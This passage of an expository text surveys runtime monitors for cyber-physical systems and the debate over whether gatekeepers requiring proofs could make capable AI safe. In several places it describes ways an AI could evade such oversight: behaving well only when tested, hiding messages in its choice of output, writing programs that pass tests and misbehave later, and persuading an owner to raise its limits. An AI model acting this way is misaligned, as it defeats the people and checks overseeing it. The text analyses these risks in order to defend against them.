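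Mitsch and Platzer tested a model monitor and a controller monitor in a simulation of a water tank with a faulty controller that set the flow every two seconds. At four seconds, the controller set too large a flow. The controller monitor rejected the command, and a backup drained the tank instead. From 12 seconds on, water entered slightly faster than the controller had commanded. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, in time for the backup to prevent an overflow. The controller monitor couldn't have detected it, because the commands were correct.

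They also generated controller monitors for models of cruise control, speed limits and a robot avoiding obstacles. The latest version of their software generated each one in at most 24 seconds. The formulas had at most 163 operations, so a small computer could evaluate them many times a second. Monitors for a whole model can be far larger. An older version of the software produced one with 19,850 operations for the speed-limit model. They generated a prediction monitor only for the water tank.

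In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later turned verified models and their monitors into verified programs and tried them on ordinary robot hardware. Strauss and Mitsch used ModelPlex monitors to measure how well simulated cars agreed with their model of RSS. During testing, the monitors can also show how close a test came to violating the model, even if no cars collided.

### When the alarm comes too late

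A monitor can detect an error almost immediately and still not prevent an accident. In the earlier example of braking near the stairs, the robot needed one metre to stop from 1 metre per second. Suppose the polish reduces its braking from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second squared. The robot starts to brake one metre from the edge. A tenth of a second later, its speed should be 0.95 metres per second but is 0.96. A good sensor could detect the difference, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can. It now needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it reaches the edge at about 0.45 metres per second and falls.

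*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) makes a related distinction between two kinds of violation. If a monitor rejects a command, the software can replace it before it takes effect, and the paper proves that the system stays safe. If the physical world departs from the model, a monitor can detect this only from the effects, which nobody can undo. For this case, the paper proves that a backup would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the deviation began. In practice, the monitor sees the deviation only at the next measurement, so the system needs enough margin to stay safe until then.

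The size of that margin depends on how wrong the model can be. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a limit on the deviation, and point out that no guarantee is possible if reality can be arbitrarily far from the model. For the robot, the designer could assume that braking never falls below 0.4. A prediction monitor would then make the robot brake 1.25 metres from the edge, in time to stop. But the limit of 0.4 is an assumption about the floor, and spilled oil could make it false.

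Some assumptions also can't be checked in time, or at all. A car can't measure how hard the car in front is able to brake until that car brakes that hard. Sensors have errors too, so a monitor may have to check whether any true value close to the reading would fit the model. No finite observation can refute a fairness assumption, so the designer can only monitor a deadline instead, such as the door opening at least once an hour. Monitoring a deadline may raise false alarms.

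### Backup controllers

A common way to respond to a monitor's alarm is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A sophisticated controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a simpler, more reliable one takes over when the monitor detects a problem. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors can do the same job as the monitors in Simplex, but they are proved correct and check the whole model as well as the controller.

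This arrangement makes the proof easier, because the designer only has to verify the simple controller and the rule for switching to it. But the simple controller also depends on a model. In the example of the two cars, the backup controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose the follower is exactly 36.3 metres behind when the leader brakes, and the switch to the backup happens on time, but the road is icy and the follower can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. In the worst case the formula allows for, it hits the stationary leader at about 12.7 metres per second (46 km/h).

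The problem is worse if one cause affects both the main controller and the backup. Ice may also be why the main controller failed, for example because it made the car respond differently from what the network learned in training. The designer should look for a backup that depends on different assumptions. For the delivery robot, a brake that grips a rail in the floor would still work on polish, although it would depend on other assumptions.

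Stopping isn't always a possible backup, either. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft avoids another by flying in a circle. Circling is safe from some positions but not others, so the pilot has to start while it is still safe.

### Learning which model is right

Instead of one model with a margin, the designer can give the agent several candidate models. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for agents that learn by trial and error:

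1. Start with a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors.
2. Allow only those actions that are safe according to every model in the set.
3. After each action, remove any model that doesn't fit what happened.

As the set of models gets smaller, the agent has more actions to choose from. For example, suppose the robot has two models, one in which its braking is 0.5 and another in which it is 0.4. At first it has to start braking 1.25 metres from the stairs. If it tests its brakes in the mail room and measures braking of 0.5, it can discard the second model and start braking one metre from the stairs instead.

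Fulton and Platzer proved that the agent never does anything unsafe, provided that one of its models is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the agent never discards it. One version of the method chooses safe actions to try to rule out models. If every state has, for each wrong model, a safe action that would expose it, this version eventually discards all the wrong models with probability one.

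They tested the method on a simulated car with cruise control. An unknown factor, different in each of 1,000 training episodes, changed the effect of the car's commands. The car never crashed, whereas it crashed 204 times with an earlier method that also used monitors but had only one model. However, the simulation was set up so that the right model was always among the candidates.

If none of the models is right, the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the cleaners have polished only the floor next to the stairs. The robot tests its brakes in the mail room, finds that they work well, discards the more cautious model and then falls. In both of its models, the floor is the same everywhere, so both are wrong. The designer could add a model in which the floor varies, but then a test in the mail room would no longer show that the shorter distance is safe.

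### How confident to be in an assumption

Monitors like those of ModelPlex return a yes or a no, but evidence about an assumption is often uncertain. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate the probability that the proof applies.

One method first verifies the system under explicit assumptions. It then builds a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and adjusts the monitors using past runs so that an assumption holds about 70% of the time when its monitor gives 70%. Finally, it combines the estimates, most simply by multiplying them. If the proof needs two assumptions and the monitors give 90% for each, the result is 81%, which is correct if the assumptions are independent. If they tend to fail together, for instance because floor polish affects both the wheels and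 the sensors, the true figure is higher, up to 90%. If they tend to fail at different times, it could be as low as 80%.

Ruchkin and colleagues also proved that when such an estimate is used to predict safety, the average error is at most the sum of three quantities: how often safe behaviour falls outside the model, how often the model behaves safely even though the assumptions are false, and the average error of the combined monitor.

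They tested the method in simulation on two systems with neural-network controllers, a car that has to gather speed to get up a hill within a time limit and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. A fin got stuck in a third of the underwater runs. When the assumptions failed, the car met its requirement only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%, so the assumptions were worth monitoring.

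The table shows how well the monitors distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones. Each figure is the chance that a monitor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 50%:

| System | First assumption alone | Second assumption alone | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| Underwater vehicle | 80% | 66% | 82% |

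Combining the monitors helped in both cases, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The combined estimates could still be too optimistic. For both systems, when the researchers sorted the estimates into ten bands, the estimate in the worst band was about 18 percentage points above the actual rate of safety. Squaring the product, which lowers every estimate, removed this optimism for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such estimates as an early warning rather than to make the final decision on whether a system is safe.

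The method also needs past runs in which the assumptions failed, to check how the monitors respond. Such runs are easy to produce in a simulator, where the researchers could make a fin stick at will. The designer of the delivery robot could produce them by polishing part of the floor, well away from the stairs, and testing the robot there, but only after recognizing polish as a possible problem.

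## Could such proofs make very capable AI safe?

Each agent discussed so far does a single job, such as carrying parcels or paying refunds. A very capable AI might write most of a company's software or run a national power grid, and might make plans its designers would never have thought of. Some researchers argue that people should let such a system act only when the action has been proved safe.

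Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

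"Safety" here has a broader meaning than in Alpern and Schneider's definition. It covers whatever requirements matter most, which could include liveness properties.

### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a program that lets an AI's output take effect only if the output comes with a valid proof. For a power grid, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers and regulators agree on a model of the grid and on a specification, such as a maximum risk of a blackout.
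2. The AI proposes a schedule for the power stations, together with a proof that the schedule meets the specification.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the schedule takes effect. Otherwise, a simpler controller that the engineers already trust keeps running the grid.

Like other certificates, the proof is easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can inspect the checker even if they can't follow the proof.

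The gatekeeper only has to check the schedule, so it doesn't matter how large or opaque the AI is. This also avoids a common objection to formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to formally verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a very capable system. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. The paper compares the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

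Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that structural engineers estimate how likely a bridge is to fail rather than guarantee that it won't. Guaranteed safe AI can also use an upper limit on the probability of failure, so the two positions are closer than they seem. The question is whether anyone could calculate a trustworthy limit.

That depends on all three components. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each one by how much safety it would provide:

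| Component | A low-ranked option | A high-ranked option |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

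A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because a proof based on an opaque simulator shows only what the simulator predicts.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson doubts that adequate models exist for the dangers that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

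Biology is even harder. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm anyone. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating about 36 trillion cells, each more complicated than that one, for years. Nobody has the measurements needed to start such a simulation either, and mapping just one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

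Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should be cautious but doesn't have to be exact, and that it should over-approximate what could happen where possible. To prove that a power line never overheats, engineers only need to show that its temperature stays below the limit, without predicting it at every moment. Similarly, the model can contain a set of things a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and the verifier has to cover them all.

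However, if a model is cautious enough, every useful proof may fail. If the model allows people in the delivery robot's building to do anything, one of them can push the robot down the stairs. The designer must then either rule out pushing, which brings back an assumption about people, or settle for a weaker claim, as in the rules for self-driving cars.

The paper also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI could cause harm by knowing about only one weakness, whereas a safety proof has to account for all of them. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't check.

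A better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then debate those assumptions and monitor some of them while the system runs.

The dispute over DNA is partly about which property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit, and Dickson's objections apply to that proposal. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. That proof would concern only the machine, and could show, for example, that it never makes a sequence outside an approved list. Biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list, but nobody would have to simulate a human body.

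An intermediate option is to block every sequence that codes for a protein that could help a virus enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies. But it wouldn't cover every danger, because DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell, as Dickson points out.

### How would a formula define harm?

Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether "take up running" is harmful depends on the health of the listener's heart, so the world model would have to include the listener. The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. As with the rescue robot, this works only if a checker can read the chatbot's beliefs, and nobody can reliably extract them from a large neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

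There is often a measurable substitute for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the specification measured harm by the number of users who go to hospital within a month, a chatbot could satisfy it by discouraging sick people from going.

Manipulation is especially hard to define. Forbidding false statements isn't enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, as Dickson notes. Forbidding the AI to change anyone's beliefs would prevent it from teaching. A more promising approach might be to define manipulation as conversation that a group of wise people would disapprove of if they understood everything about it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hypothetical judgements of this kind as a possible way to define harm. But the verifier would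 then need a model of the wise people. If that model is a trained neural network, the proof shows only that the network predicts approval, and a capable AI might find ways of manipulating people that the network fails to detect.

Another option is to learn the specification from people's behaviour, but many preferences can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or be afraid of lifts, and seeing them take the stairs another thousand times won't show which. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most sources of data leave some ambiguity of this kind even with unlimited data.

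They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. They also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree so that people can choose between them. Both points are fair, but errors in the specification are particularly important with a gatekeeper, because the AI's task is to find something that satisfies the formula, and a more capable AI will be better at finding solutions that exploit gaps in it. Even a fairly simple synthesis tool produced the robot that blocked a passage to falsify its own environment assumption.

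A gatekeeper also has to deal with messages hidden in acceptable outputs. If a million schedules satisfy the power grid's specification, the AI can convey about 20 bits of information by choosing one of them, perhaps to another AI. To limit this, the gatekeeper could require a proof that the solution is unique, for example because no other schedule is as cheap. The AI can then only supply the solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. This works for problems with a single best answer, but not for writing an essay or giving someone advice.

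### Programs that no verifier can judge

Some critics think the project is impossible because of undecidability, which means that no general procedure can answer certain questions about programs. Suppose a verifier could always tell correctly whether a program is "safe" or "unsafe", meaning whether it will ever send the delivery robot into the stairwell. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, sends the robot into the stairwell if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer is wrong, so no such verifier exists.

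This is a variant of Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI. For a rule like "never do this", running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule. For a rule like "eventually answer every request", no such system can confirm every case of obedience, and none can confirm every violation.

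The troublesome programs can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved the conjecture.

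It is still possible to prove that a particular program, such as the delivery robot's controller, is safe. No method can judge every program, but a gatekeeper doesn't need one, because it can reject any program that comes without a proof. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building systems out of simple parts that come with proofs. Engineers can design a system to be provable from the start instead of having to take whatever program they are given.

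Pérez-Acle states precisely what the gatekeeper needs. Let *P* be the set of programs that obey the rules and *O* the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit. It then needs a set *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

and a procedure that decides whether a program is in *A*. If *O* is all of *P*, this is impossible for the rules above. If *O* contains only programs of some recognisable form, it can be easy. Existing systems work in this way. The verifier for eBPF, which lets people add programs to the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

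Its drawback is the number of useful programs it rejects. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Methods that never gave a wrong answer determined whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases. A cruder test, which accepted only systems that never mentioned the forbidden action, did worse as the systems grew, accepting 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

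The troublesome cases were also rare in a sample of 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and running a program for 128 steps revealed every violation the study could identify. But a capable AI that wanted to deceive the gatekeeper could deliberately write a program that behaves well until the test is over, which is a good reason to demand a proof.

Finite memory solves the problem in theory, because a computer with finite memory has finitely many states to check, but 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt removes only one obstacle. No procedure can decide for every logical statement whether it is true in all finite structures, and even checking structures of a single size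 may take far too long. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete.

These results are also about the hardest cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too, yet the best tool in the 2026 competition settled most of the problems. Still, these results show that nobody should expect a verifier that is fast and always has an answer.

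### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar program to prove something that sounds more alarming. They define three properties of an AI:

- It is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

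They prove that no AI can have all three. In the simplest version, a program *G* queries the AI on whether *G* always halts. If the AI answers yes, *G* runs for ever. Otherwise, *G* halts. An accurate AI can't answer yes, because that would make its answer false, so *G* halts. Anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can follow this argument and prove that *G* halts, but the AI can never give that answer. The same argument applies to whether a program enters a "harmful" state.

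The theorem doesn't show that a safe AI must be less capable than a person in any practical sense. Under the definition, an AI lacks human-level reasoning if it fails on a single problem, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge it could still solve a vast number of others. People can solve the problem it fails on only because they assume that the AI is accurate. We could also write a similar program that depends on a particular person's answers, and that person couldn't judge it correctly.

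Accuracy is also not the same as safety. An AI that answers every question correctly could still help someone make a weapon, and a dangerous AI could meet the definition of accuracy by always saying "don't know". The theorem has little practical effect on a gatekeeper, which will have to reject *G* and other harmless programs of the same kind.

### AI that writes the proofs

In 2024, the work of writing proofs seemed a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to train an AI on mathematics and computer science to do much of this work. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but predicted that it would not help greatly with the whole task, including the modelling, until superintelligence, if ever.

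AI has since become very good at finding proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find good approximate solutions. The release, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, included a version for the proof checker Lean. The difficulty of finding proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to gatekeepers than it was in 2024.

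But a famous conjecture is unusually convenient to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on its exact wording long before anyone proved it, and its truth doesn't depend on what happens in the world. For a theorem about a power grid, someone has to write a long description of the grid. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) concludes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

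AI can help to write those too, but a proof checker can't catch its mistakes there. Suppose engineers ask for a guarantee that the grid never cuts off a hospital, and the AI takes its list of hospitals from an old file. The proof may be correct, but the guarantee won't cover a hospital that opened after the file was made. Ammann wants tools that show people hidden assumptions and unexpected cases, so that a small team can audit the work of many AI agents. She lists as an open question how reliable and steerable AI remains, because that affects how much of this work it can do.

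### A change of course at ARIA

Ammann directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that puts these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

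In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of plan because AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme cancelled its £18 million plan to develop specialised AI that could use its tools, and moved the money into the tools themselves. These include languages for writing models and software for storing and checking large numbers of proofs.

In a programme thesis published in May 2026, Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

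A gatekeeper gives no protection against an AI whose owner doesn't use one, and owners may not want to accept the delays and rejected plans. To solve this, Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Without such a law, it may not help much to build AI systems that only answer questions and never act. Hatfield-Dodds points out that someone can turn such a system into an agent simply by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and automatically carrying out the answer.

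### Where proofs are most likely to help

The case is strongest for software. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI translates a program from C into Rust and proves that the new version behaves the same as the old one. The old program supplies most of the specification, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

In HACMS, a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system core also withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The work needed to verify software has tended to grow quickly with the size of the system, but AI may change that.

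Better software would make it harder for a dangerous AI, or a person using one, to break into other computers. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software for reasons like this but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A proof that nobody can log in without the right password doesn't help if an AI persuades an employee to reveal the password.

Hardware is a promising area too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in certain places, stop after a set time or can be switched off remotely. These properties are simple to state and don't depend on the AI's goals. However, attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware. The proposed chips would therefore need to detect tampering and erase their secret keys in response.

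Buyers would also need to know that the chip in front of them is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks this would take intensive, continuous inspection, and that AI companies are unlikely to agree to it. Users of a chatbot on a distant server have no direct way to check. Ammann treats the problem as unsolved but hopes cryptography can help.

The case for such proofs is reasonably good for physical systems with clear boundaries, such as power grids and supply chains. Engineers already have models of these systems, can allow for uncertain quantities such as demand, and can often fall back on an older controller. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team working on supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now developing and testing systems with companies. A supply chain involves many people, but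 the model can represent most of them through orders, stocks and delivery times.

Climate and biology are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that designs ways of altering the climate and proves that they would stabilise it without damaging ecosystems. Ammann's plans for scientific models are more modest. She suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, because scientists are often unsure what causes what.

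The case that such proofs could make AI safe is weakest for an AI that acts freely among people. Suppose a personal assistant can read its owner's email, write to anyone and spend money. A designer could prove that it never pays out more than £100 a day, never attaches a file marked confidential and never writes to an address outside an approved list. Those limits would prevent much damage, and the proofs would involve only ordinary software. But the proofs wouldn't show that the assistant's advice is good, or stop it from persuading its owner to raise the limits.
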